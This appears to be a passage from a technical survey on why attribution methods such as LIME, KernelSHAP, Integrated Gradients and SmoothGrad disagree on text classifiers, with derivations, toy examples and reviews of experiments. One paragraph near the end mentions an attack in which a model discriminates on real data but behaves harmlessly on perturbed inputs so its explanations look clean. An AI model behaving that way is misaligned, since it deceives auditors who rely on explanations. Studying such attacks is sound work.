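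For each pair of methods, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues took the top 20 tokens by absolute score and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average over all pairs was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and LIME had the highest average, 0.31, while LIME and Gradient × Input had 0.28. The researchers conclude that methods from the same family agree most.

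The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the comparison covers only five abstracts, one for each category. SHAP and LIME were the closest pair on only one of them, an abstract about a blood-pressure drug, where their index was 0.53. Without that abstract, their average would fall to 0.26, below the 0.28 for LIME and Gradient × Input on the same four texts. The low overall agreement is more believable than the ranking of the pairs, since no pair averaged above 0.31.

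The same five abstracts support a second claim, that methods agree more in categories where the classifier does well. The average index was 0.33 for tumours, where the model found 86% of the cases, and 0.17 for general conditions, where it found 6%. If this held up, low agreement could warn that a prediction is unreliable. But the model classified all five abstracts correctly, so the warning would have been wrong for the one with the lowest agreement.

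*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients and a second gradient method on SST-2. The two gradient methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 across the three pairs. This looks like the pattern on AG News, but the methods scored 116 internal features of a language model rather than words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A classifier that reads such features may be much closer to a simple sum than one that reads a sentence, which would make the methods more likely to agree.

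Averaging scores over many texts can also make agreement look high. *CALM* (2026), which presents a language model designed to account for cultural context, plots the 50 tokens with the highest average SHAP and LIME scores over a test set of stereotypes. The methods largely agree on these tokens, and both give high scores to "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist", words that would affect the output in almost any sentence. Two methods could agree on such averages and still rank the words of a particular sentence differently, because errors in individual texts tend to cancel out over a test set.

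Individual examples show differences. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the 10% of tokens that each of several methods ranks highest for sentiment predictions by Llama, a family of large language models. For a positive review, the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, selects "engrossing" and "never boring", while the attention and gradient methods select these cues less consistently. For a long negative review, other methods tend to mark isolated tokens such as "positive" and can miss the phrase that decides the verdict. Authors choose such examples to show their own method at its best, so the examples don't show how common such disagreement is.

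*XAI-Units* (2025) offers indirect evidence from a test of five methods on two versions of a fine-tuned language model. The two methods that worked best were removing one feature at a time and estimating Shapley values by sampling, while methods that fit a linear surrogate did poorly. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions. All of them except Integrated Gradients delete parts of the input, so much of the difference on this task was among deletion methods, not just between them and the gradient-based method.

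Another indirect test is to train a model on one method's scores and see whether another method's scores also change. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* fine-tuned language models so that the attributions for their answers would match the attributions for the explanations they write. Training with LIME improved the match as measured by LIME, but hardly as measured by a form of Integrated Gradients, and the reverse was true of training with Integrated Gradients. When the paper also checked the results with KernelSHAP, the improvements again appeared mostly under the method used for training. If LIME and KernelSHAP had been measuring nearly the same thing in these models, as their shared procedure might suggest, much of the improvement under one should have appeared under the other.

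## Why do surrogate methods and gradient methods give different answers?

Surrogate methods and gradient methods disagree largely because they describe how the classifier behaves on different inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP use versions of the text with many words missing, while Gradient, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad use the text itself or inputs close to it. If the classifier behaves differently on these two kinds of input, both families can describe it correctly and still rank the words differently. This explanation works well for small examples and tabular data, but it only partly fits the measurements on text.

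### One recipe for six methods

Han and colleagues wrote all six methods as versions of one procedure, which they call local function approximation. The procedure alters the input at random, finds the linear model *g* that comes closest to the classifier *f* on the altered inputs, and reports the weights of *g* as the scores:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \text{ linear}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

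Here $x_0$ is the original input, $\xi$ is the random change, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of such changes, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far *g* is from *f*. The choice of neighbourhood and loss determines the method.

| Method | Altered inputs | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients of *f* |
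| SmoothGrad | $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradients of *f* |
| Gradient × Input | $x_0$ times a number just below 1 | Gradients of *f* |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_0$ times a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients of *f* |
| LIME | $x_0$ times a mask, with less weight for emptier masks | Outputs of *f* |
| KernelSHAP | $x_0$ times a mask, with Shapley weights | Outputs of *f* |

The Integrated Gradients row assumes a baseline of zero. The LIME row describes a version that keeps each word with probability 0.5, as Captum's implementation does. The original LIME software for text first draws the number of words to delete. It fits the same recipe but uses a different neighbourhood.

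The equivalence holds almost by definition for LIME and KernelSHAP, because both already fit a linear model by weighted least squares. Han and colleagues only had to turn the weights on the masks into a neighbourhood, which is a distribution from which masks are drawn. With enough samples, giving a mask three times the weight has the same effect as drawing it three times as often.

The gradient methods don't fit a model to anything, so they need a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs. Han and colleagues call it gradient matching. A linear model has the same slope *w* everywhere, so for SmoothGrad the quantity to minimise is

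$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w \big\rVert^2$$

The mean of a set of vectors minimizes the average squared distance to them, so the best *w* is the average gradient over the noisy inputs. SmoothGrad defines its scores as this average. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average approaches the gradient at $x_0$.

For Integrated Gradients, the random change is a multiplier $\alpha$, and the loss uses slopes with respect to the multiplier. By the chain rule, these are the gradients times the input, so the solution is

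$$w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\nabla f(\alpha x_0)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. If $\alpha$ only takes values just below 1, this becomes Gradient × Input.

This proof is perhaps too easy. Any average of gradients minimises a gradient-matching loss over the inputs where those gradients were computed, so we learn little about a method by writing it in this form. A more interesting question is whether matching gradients and matching outputs give the same scores.

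### The same scores without gradients

They do for Gaussian noise, as Agarwal and colleagues proved with a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, called C-LIME. It adds the same noise as SmoothGrad but records only the outputs, and then fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It has no distance weights and no penalty on large coefficients. With enough samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and $a$ is the noisy input, the score of its *i*-th number is

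$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(f(a),\, a_i\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the usual slope of a regression line, a covariance divided by a variance. It equals SmoothGrad's average gradient because, when $a$ is normally distributed, the covariance of $f(a)$ with $a_i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative of *f* with respect to $a_i$ (Stein's lemma).

On the three-word review, C-LIME therefore gives "superb" and "moving" scores of 0 and "film" a score of 0.1. Like LIME, it fits a regression to the classifier's outputs and never computes a derivative, yet it ranks "film" first. So the regression can't be why LIME differs from SmoothGrad. The important difference is that LIME deletes whole words, whereas C-LIME makes small changes to numerical inputs.

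C-LIME would be a poor choice for real text because its regression needs at least one sample for every number in every embedding. SmoothGrad computes the slope in every direction with a single backward pass. Agarwal and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad stabilized with fewer samples than C-LIME in experiments on synthetic, online shopping and finance data.

Outputs can't always replace gradients, though. On the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from a zero baseline, every word's embedding is scaled by the same fraction at each point. A regression on the outputs along that line couldn't separate the words' contributions, so for Integrated Gradients the choice of loss matters as well as the neighbourhood.

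### When the classifier is linear

Even when the classifier is just a weighted sum, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the six methods give two different answers. Gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights $w_i$. With a baseline of zero, the other four methods return $w_i x_i$, the weight times the input. A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere, so the difference does not come from where each method measures the slope.

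Han and colleagues trace this to what the linear model *g* takes as input. In the four methods that multiply, *g* takes the multiplier or mask instead of the altered input. Switching feature *i*'s mask entry from 0 to 1 changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which becomes the feature's score. If *g* took the altered input itself, Integrated Gradients would lose its final multiplication and Gradient × Input would become Gradient.

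This difference can reverse a ranking. If two features have weights 2 and 0.5 and values 0.1 and 3, the gradient method scores them 2 and 0.5, while KernelSHAP scores them 0.2 and 1.5. The first feature has the larger effect per unit, but the second contributes more to this output.

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two tables. One contains 2,938 World Health Organization records on countries, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other contains 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting repayment. For each table, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained 100 test cases.

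In their first experiment, they ran Captum's versions of the six methods and of occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. They also computed scores for each method by directly minimising the corresponding loss in the framework. On a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy, the two sets of scores closely matched for each method. The methods also formed two clusters, one with Gradient and SmoothGrad and the other with LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. The other models and the credit data gave similar results.

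The second experiment applied the explanation methods to the linear regression itself, whose weights are known. Gradient and SmoothGrad returned the weights, and the other methods returned the weights times the inputs, as the theory predicts. Logistic regression on the credit data showed the same pattern.

The clusters on the neural networks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theory guarantees the two clusters for a linear model and these networks may have been nearly linear. On life expectancy, the network's test error was only 16% lower than linear regression's. On credit, the networks classified 75% of the test cases correctly, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

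### The three-word review under all six methods

The toy model $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$ isn't linear, and the methods differ on it in other ways. In the last column, the embedding of "film" is 5 instead of 1 and its coefficient is 0.02 instead of 0.1, so the model's output doesn't change for any text.

| Method | "superb" | "moving" | "film" | "film", rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
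| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Multiplying by the input explains the last column. Gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect of one unit of embedding, so they are the only methods whose score for "film" changes when the embedding is rescaled. In the original review every embedding is 1, so multiplying by it has no effect.

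Every other difference in the table comes from the interaction between the two praise words. Without the term $-x_1x_2$, all six methods would give "superb" and "moving" a score of 1 and "film" a score of 0.1. The term makes the score for "superb" depend on how much of "moving" is present in the neighbourhood. Gradient, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad keep all of "moving" on average, which gives "superb" a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP keep half of it on average, which gives 0.5. LIME's score is between 0 and 0.5 because its weights favour texts that keep most of their words.

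Here, the saturation that produces the zeros comes from the interaction, but a function of a single input can saturate too. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives *x* a score of 0.993, and KernelSHAP would give the same score, but the gradient is only 0.034.

Deleting a word gives a very different result from nudging its embedding in the exponential example, but not in the review. Removing only "superb" leaves the review's score at 1.1, so occlusion gives 0, 0 and 0.1, the same as Gradient × Input. The praise words get credit only from methods that also delete or fade the other words. LIME and KernelSHAP delete several words at once, and Integrated Gradients fades them all. "Deletion versus nudging" therefore covers two differences, how far a method moves each word and whether it moves the others at the same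 time.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of interactions more generally and distinguishes three ways to measure a feature's effect. The pure effect is the change in the model's output when the feature is added to an empty input, and the full effect is the change when it is removed from the complete input. The partial effect is the Shapley value. For "superb", the pure effect is 1, the full effect 0 and the partial effect 0.5.

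Herbinger and colleagues proved that if two of these measures represent missing features in the same way, their scores for a feature differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. The only interaction in the review is −1. The full effect of "superb" includes all of it and the Shapley value includes half, so the two scores differ by 0.5. The theorem covers methods that remove features, such as KernelSHAP, but not gradients. Gradient × Input matches the full effect here only because the toy model's output is linear in each word when the others are held fixed.

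The methods differ more when more words have to occur together. Suppose a classifier's output is the product of four presence values between 0 and 1, one for each word of a phrase, so the output is 1 if all four words are present and 0 if any is missing. When all four are present, Gradient × Input gives each word a score of 1, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP give each word 0.25.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyzes a similar case for LIME, using a detector for a shape that spans *p* patches of an image. Each patch gets a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$, or 0.125 for four patches. LIME for images removes each patch with probability 0.5, as Captum's LIME does with words, so the result should carry over roughly to phrases. For the same output of 1, the four scores would then add up to 4 under Gradient × Input, 1 under Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP,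 and 0.5 under this version of LIME.

### No linear formula fits everywhere

A linear formula can't reproduce an interaction exactly, so every method must be wrong on some inputs. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error over all possible inputs that any linear model can achieve. However well an explanation fits the classifier in its own neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood.

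The proof starts with the input where the explanation's error is largest. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that one. Because the explanation is itself a linear model, its largest error can't be smaller than the lowest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve.

In the three-word review, every linear formula is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the eight possible texts. Gradient's scores give the formula $1 + 0.1\,x_3$ when the constant is set to match the full review's score. This formula is exact as long as at least one praise word remains, but it is off by 1 when both are gone. KernelSHAP's formula, $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$, is exact when both praise words are present or both are absent, but it is off by 0.5 when only one is missing. Gradient's formula is therefore better here for predicting the effect of cutting a single word,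 while KernelSHAP's is better for showing what makes up the review's score.

The theorem matters less in practice than its name suggests. It proves that there is a neighbourhood where the explanation fits the classifier poorly, but that neighbourhood may include an input nobody cares about, such as a random string of tokens, and may not be one that any other method uses. The theorem also doesn't show how often real methods disagree or by how much. For a linear classifier, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

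In any stated neighbourhood, some linear model fits best, so the theorem also doesn't imply that all explanations are equally good. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues found that which methods scored best on a test depended on how the test altered the inputs.

### Does the theory hold for text?

In theory, when a classifier is close to linear, the gradient methods Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input should agree with the surrogate methods LIME and KernelSHAP, while Gradient and SmoothGrad should give different answers.

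Evidence from other kinds of data mostly fits, including the pairs of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues found on the table of criminal defendants. Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on the same data and found that methods other than plain gradients gave a feature highly correlated scores across defendants, even when they ranked one defendant's features differently. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that LIME's score for a patch is close to the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores if the model is smooth enough.

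There is also some theoretical support for text. Lopardo and colleagues derived LIME's scores for the one-layer attention classifier whose gradient appeared earlier. For long texts, and with one attention head, LIME's score for the word at position *t* is roughly proportional to

$$\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t \;-\; \alpha_{h,t}\, w \cdot v_{h,t}$$

The first part is the word's contribution to the output, which is its attention weight times the value it passes on. The second is what the placeholder for unknown words, marked *h*, would contribute at the same position.

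On this model, Gradient × Input also contains the term $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, but it adds a term for how the attention weight changes as the embedding changes, while LIME subtracts the placeholder's contribution. A word that contributes as much as the placeholder therefore gets a LIME score near zero, even if its Gradient × Input score is large. Lopardo and colleagues found that the formula for LIME closely matched real LIME runs on a 99-token review. However, the classifier has only one layer, and they warn that errors in such approximations could build up over several layers.

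Measurements on deeper text classifiers don't match the groups the theory predicts. On AG News, the four gradient methods were closest to one another, although the theory puts them in different groups. On e-SNLI, Gradient was closer to LIME than to Gradient × Input.

One possible reason is that these classifiers are strongly nonlinear. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the predicted groups depend only on whether a method multiplies by the input. In a nonlinear model, they also depend on where a method measures the slope. Gradient and Gradient × Input measure it at the text itself, and SmoothGrad measures it nearby, so these three could be close to one another, with Integrated Gradients further away and the two surrogate methods further still. Krishna and colleagues found roughly this pattern on AG News. But the same reasoning would put Gradient close to Gradient × Input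 on e-SNLI, where it wasn't, so nonlinearity is at most part of the answer.

The disagreement may also come from the step that turns each word's gradient vector into one score. Tabular data doesn't need this step because each feature is a single number. For text, it can make the methods disagree even when the classifier is linear. If a classifier applies one set of weights to the sum of the embeddings, every word has the same gradient, so the L2 norm gives every word the same score, while methods that multiply the gradient by the input can still rank the words.

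The framework doesn't cover this version of Gradient. Han and colleagues exclude methods that return unsigned gradients because scores that can't be negative can't recover a model's negative weights, and the same objection applies to norms. Krishna and colleagues don't report how they reduced the vectors on AG News. If, for example, they multiplied the gradient by the embedding and then took the norm, Gradient × Input would lose its signs and probably look more like Gradient.

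Deleting words may also produce inputs further from the training data than deleting features from a table does. Han and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so setting one to zero still gave a value that occurs in the data. A review with half its words missing is a much more unusual input. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. They cite an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the altered inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP produce, so its explanations look harmless too. Ordinary classifiers aren't designed to deceive, but the attack shows that a model can behave very differently on altered inputs than on real data. If text classifiers give odd outputs on fragments, that would be consistent with KernelSHAP's low agreement with the other methods on AG News.

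These explanations are all untested. The experiments on AG News and e-SNLI used different models, tasks and versions of SHAP, and neither varied the classifier's curvature, how the gradient vectors were reduced, or how realistic the deletions were while holding the rest fixed.

### Should the methods agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey argue that methods computing different quantities needn't agree. More generally, they hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a definition of missing features, a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model".

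This principle is right that a gap between Gradient and KernelSHAP is not a sign that one of them is broken. On a linear classifier, the two can rank features in opposite orders and both be exactly right. But the principle goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing about the model from such gaps. In the three-word review, removing the product term makes all six methods agree, even though their baselines, paths and altered inputs stay the same, so the disagreement depended on the model as well as on how the methods were set up.

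Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differ only in where they measure the slope. If both use the same output and sum each word's vector into a score, and the numerical error is small, a gap between their scores means that the slope changes somewhere on the line between the baseline and the text. The classifier therefore saturates, combines words or is otherwise nonlinear along that line, but the gap doesn't show which words are involved.

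## How much disagreement comes from settings rather than methods?

Changing one method's settings can alter its word ranking as much as switching to another method. These settings include the random sample, the baseline, the output to explain and the treatment of word pieces. The experiments on AG News and e-SNLI ran most methods in a single configuration, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from settings.

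### One method against itself

The clearest evidence comes from the planted-token tests by Bastings and colleagues. In the simplest version, a single token inserted into film reviews and Wikipedia comments determined the label. They ran several configurations of each method on the same BERT model and texts, so we can calculate from their results the minimum share of texts on which two configurations choose different top tokens. If one configuration ranks the planted token first in 99% of the texts and another in 28%, their top tokens must differ in at least 71%. The table gives one of the largest gaps for each setting.

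| Method | Settings compared | Texts | Planted token first | Top token differs in at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Mask or padding token as baseline | IMDb reviews | 99%, 28% | 71% |
| Gradient | L2 norm or mean | IMDb reviews | 99%, 39% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | Logit or probability | Wikipedia comments | 69%, 27% | 42% |
| LIME | 3,000 or 100 samples | Wikipedia comments | 94%, 59% | 35% |
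| LIME | Deleting words or masking them | IMDb reviews | 100%, 93% | 7% |

By contrast, LIME with 3,000 samples and Gradient with the L2 norm each ranked the planted token first in 99% of the IMDb reviews. So these two methods, which come from different families, ranked the same token first in at least 98% of the reviews.

Each figure comes from one trained model and one run. The test is also artificial, because a single token decides the label. That should make it easier for configurations to agree on the top token, so they may well disagree more often on ordinary reviews, where several words matter.

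### Random samples

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from a random sample of masks, so a new sample gives slightly different scores. Suppose each mask keeps each word with probability one half, and the classifier's outputs scatter around the fitted formula with standard deviation $\sigma$. With *n* masks and an ordinary least-squares fit, the standard error of a word's score is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

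If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.009 with 500 masks and 0.003 with 5,000. With 500 masks, two words whose scores differ by less than 0.01 can easily swap places between runs. The strongest words will usually stay at the top of the ranking, but the many weak words in a news text may change order each time.

The AG News experiment used 500 masks for texts of about 44 words because additional masks hardly changed the scores. That check compared scores by Euclidean distance. Swapping the order of two nearly tied words barely changes this distance but does change a rank correlation over all the words.

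Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how the number of samples affects LIME's explanations of text classifiers. They explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and DistilBERT with 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and compared the results with explanations from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts, and 71.5% on IMDb. Longer texts generally need more samples, and on IMDb small changes in the number made a large difference below 4,000. Each run probably also drew new random masks, so these figures combine the effect of changing the number of samples with the effect of changing the masks. Burger and colleagues also warn that experiments with only 500 samples greatly overestimate how unstable LIME is.

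LIME's regression can add to the instability. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times to explain one prediction made on medical data by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The top five features varied between runs. The paper attributes this partly to the random samples and partly to the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero but can still let irrelevant features into the list.

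*Green LIME* (2025) describes instability between runs as the most frequent criticism of LIME, and notes that fixing the random seed prevents it. Fixing the seed makes the list reproducible but doesn't make the scores more accurate, and another seed would still have given a different list.

Language models can add a second source of randomness. If a model writes its label as text and samples each token from its predicted probabilities, the same masked input can produce different labels. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that the usual guarantees of Shapley values then hold for only some implementations. Reading the label's probability directly from the model avoids this randomness.

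Changing the seed used to train the classifier changes the classifier itself. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained convolutional text classifiers with 100 seeds and found that LIME's top words on AG News and film reviews often depended on the seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same non-text data and found that 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order in the SHAP rankings. These changes may be faithful, since two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words. Even so, a comparison of methods on one trained model may not hold for another.

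### LIME's bandwidth

Taking more samples can't remove disagreement caused by LIME's bandwidth, because the scores converge to a different limit for each bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one text. The score was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, including at the default of 0.25.

At the default bandwidth, a text with half its words left has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.01 at a bandwidth of 0.1. The narrow bandwidth therefore captures the effect of "came" when most of the text is present, while the default also includes its effect in fragments. Because "came" interacts with other words, its estimated effect can be negative at the narrow bandwidth and positive at the default. Both signs would then be correct for their own neighbourhood, but a user who sees only the default result will not know that the sign depends on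 the bandwidth.

### What replaces a missing word

A surrogate method can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. Deleting the word moves the later words forward and puts words side by side that were apart. A placeholder keeps the positions but adds a token that the classifier may treat as evidence. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies KernelSHAP to a model that reads images and text, compares three ways to represent missing text. The first hides the token from the model's attention, and the other two replace its embedding with the padding token's embedding or the average text embedding.

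In the planted-token test, the method of removing words made little difference when a single token determined the label, but it mattered more when the label depended on two tokens together. On short film reviews, LIME with 3,000 samples found 88% of the planted tokens when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 62% when it used the mask token and 63% when it deleted words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better than the mask token because BERT had seen it while learning the task. On the LSTM, deletion sometimes did better than the unknown-word token.

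Placeholders can also push predictions towards one class, whatever the missing words were. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures this missingness bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when parts of the inputs are missing. For text, Sridhar, Xue and Wong ran Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions in which they had replaced words with a placeholder. They report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

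If the push depends only on how many words are missing, it adds the same amount to every word's score within each method, because LIME and KernelSHAP both treat the words symmetrically. This keeps the order of the signed scores the same, but it can change the order of the absolute scores and flip some signs. For example, adding 0.01 turns a score of −0.005 into 0.005. The amount added differs between the two methods because KernelSHAP gives nearly empty texts far more weight than LIME does. If the push also depends on which words remain, the order of the signed scores can change too.

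Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias on text, images and tables by fitting a linear adjustment to the model's logits on masked inputs. They show that the adjustment also improved LIME and SHAP explanations, but only on brain scans, so its effect on word rankings is unknown.

*SyntaxShap* (2024) found less reason for concern. It tested explanations by removing the tokens they rated unimportant, either hiding them from attention or replacing them with random tokens. The choice made little difference for the language model Mistral 7B and a slight difference for the older GPT-2. The explanation methods ranked in the same order either way. However, the paper varied the removal method when evaluating explanations, and varying it when computing the importance scores could have a larger effect.

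### The baseline of Integrated Gradients

Methods that use a baseline score each feature relative to it, so changing the baseline can change the score. Koenen and Wright illustrate this with a feature that averages 2 and adds its own value to the target. When the feature equals 2, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of about 2 with a baseline of zero, but about 0 with the average as the baseline, because the feature is then no different from the baseline.

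The same thing happens with text. Suppose a classifier adds up the embeddings of all the tokens and applies one vector of weights *w* to the sum. With the embedding *b* as the baseline at every position, a token's score is

$$w \cdot (e_t - b)$$

Changing *b* shifts every score by the same amount. If three words score 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, a shift of −0.4 gives 0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The word that had the largest absolute score now has the smallest. In a deep network, the gradients along the path change too, so scores can shift by different amounts for different words, which can change their signed order too.

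No baseline for Integrated Gradients was reliably best for BERT in the planted-token test. On short film reviews, Integrated Gradients ranked the planted token first in 79% of texts with the padding token as the baseline, 71% with the mask token and 29% with the zero vector. On the longer IMDb reviews, the padding token did worst at 28%, compared with 99% for the mask token and 59% for the zero vector. A researcher who tested only the padding token could therefore rate Integrated Gradients as good or poor, depending on the reviews.

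### Logit or probability

With two classes, explaining the probability instead of the logit doesn't change how Gradient or Gradient × Input ranks the words, but with more classes it can. If $f_k$ is the logit of class *k* and $p_k$ its probability, the gradient of the probability of class *c* is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla f_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k\Big)$$

This formula also contains the gradients of the other classes' logits. A word that raises both the Sports and Business logits can therefore rank high when the user explains the Sports logit and low when the user explains the Sports probability. AG News has four classes, so the choice between logit and probability can affect even the simplest gradient method.

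Integrated Gradients can give different results for the probability and the logit even with only two classes. It averages gradients from many points between the baseline and the text, and the factor $p(1-p)$ differs from point to point. Explaining the probability therefore gives most weight to the points where the classifier is undecided. The probability can also change abruptly there, so the average needs more points. When Bastings and colleagues explained the probability with the mask token as the baseline, going from 100 to 1,000 points raised the share of planted tokens found from 37% to 48% in one test with two tokens. The extra points made no difference for the logit.

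When a surrogate method explains the probability, two words can be redundant even though their effects on the logit simply add. Suppose the logit is $-1 + 4x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ show whether two words are present. The second word always adds 2 to the logit, but it raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 when the first word is absent and only from 0.95 to 0.99 when the first word is present. So a method that explains the probability can disagree with one that explains the logit, even when the logit is a plain sum.

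### Word pieces

When a classifier splits a word into pieces, the user has to decide how to combine the pieces' scores. *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, and gives the example of "ailments", split into "ai", "lm" and "ents". Averaging puts words split into several pieces at a disadvantage. If the three pieces scored 0.30, 0 and 0.15, "ailments" would get 0.15 by averaging and 0.45 by adding, so a one-piece word with a score of 0.25 would outrank it only under averaging. Adding is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP because it preserves the total score, but neither rule has a clear justification for gradient norms.

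A surrogate method can avoid having to combine scores for word pieces by removing whole words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that lets users choose tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences as the units to remove. The paper recommends care with single tokens, since removing one piece of "spending" or one part of a city's name can leave unnatural text. But removing a whole word measures the joint effect of its pieces, which may not equal the sum of their separate effects, so word scores and piece scores can differ even when both come from LIME.

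### Tokens or phrases

Some disagreements may arise because two methods pick neighbouring tokens, which are counted as different answers. Kamp and colleagues examined this in 2024, using the same e-SNLI sentence pairs and DistilBERT model as in their earlier comparison. They first looked at the kinds of words each method puts in its top four. Partition SHAP, LIME and Gradient favoured similar kinds of words, close to those that human annotators favoured. Gradient × Input and the two versions of Integrated Gradients formed another group, although the version that multiplies by the input fell partly between the two groups.

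Partition SHAP, LIME and Gradient also agreed relatively well on individual tokens. In the second group, Gradient × Input and the version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication favoured similar kinds of words, but their agreement on individual tokens was at about chance level, both with each other and with every other method.

About 10% of the top four tokens in the second group were punctuation marks. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may detect roughly where an important signal is without finding the exact word. But a sentence pair has 24.4 tokens on average and normally two full stops, so choosing tokens at random would give about 8% punctuation. A simpler explanation may be that these methods are not much better than chance at avoiding punctuation.

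The researchers also examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Gradient selected the noun in 99% of them, and in nearly half of those cases Gradient × Input selected the determiner. The researchers interpret this as a systematic difference in preference. However, Gradient × Input selected 60% of all the tokens in these phrases, an average of 1.2 per phrase, so it must have selected the noun in roughly three-quarters of them. It also seems to favour nouns, but less strongly than Gradient does.

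They then compared methods by phrase, counting a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. They set the length of each list using the peak rule from their earlier paper. Their agreement measure ranges from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

| | By token | By phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| LIME and Partition SHAP | 0.78 | 0.82 |
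| Chance, lists of four tokens | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Chance, each method's scores shuffled | 0.56–0.60 | 0.64–0.69 |

The average pair beats chance by only about 0.03 for both phrases and tokens when chance is estimated by shuffling each method's own scores. The chance levels for lists of four make comparing by phrase look better, with margins of 0.12 for phrases and 0.07 for tokens. But those levels don't account for the peak rule usually selecting more than four tokens, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

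LIME and Partition SHAP, the closest pair, agree about 49% of the way from the level of shuffled scores to the maximum possible, whether one compares tokens or phrases. Most of the apparent gain from comparing phrases therefore seems to arise because a sentence has fewer phrases than tokens, so two lists are more likely to overlap by chance.

The rule for list length made more difference. When the researchers ignored negative scores in calculating the cutoff, the average Gradient × Input list shrank from 6.8 tokens to 3.5. LIME and Partition SHAP then achieved about 58% of the possible improvement, again for both tokens and phrases.

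### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same trained model, the same output and the same units for every method. Where possible, it also represents missing words the same way. If LIME replaces words with the mask token, Integrated Gradients should start from the mask token as well. The comparison has to rank words by signed scores for every method or by absolute scores for every method, and use the same rule to decide how many words to list. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such choices alongside the scores.

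Random noise needs separate treatment, because two runs with identical settings can still differ. If the noise in two methods is independent, a standard result in statistics gives the correlation one should expect between their scores:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

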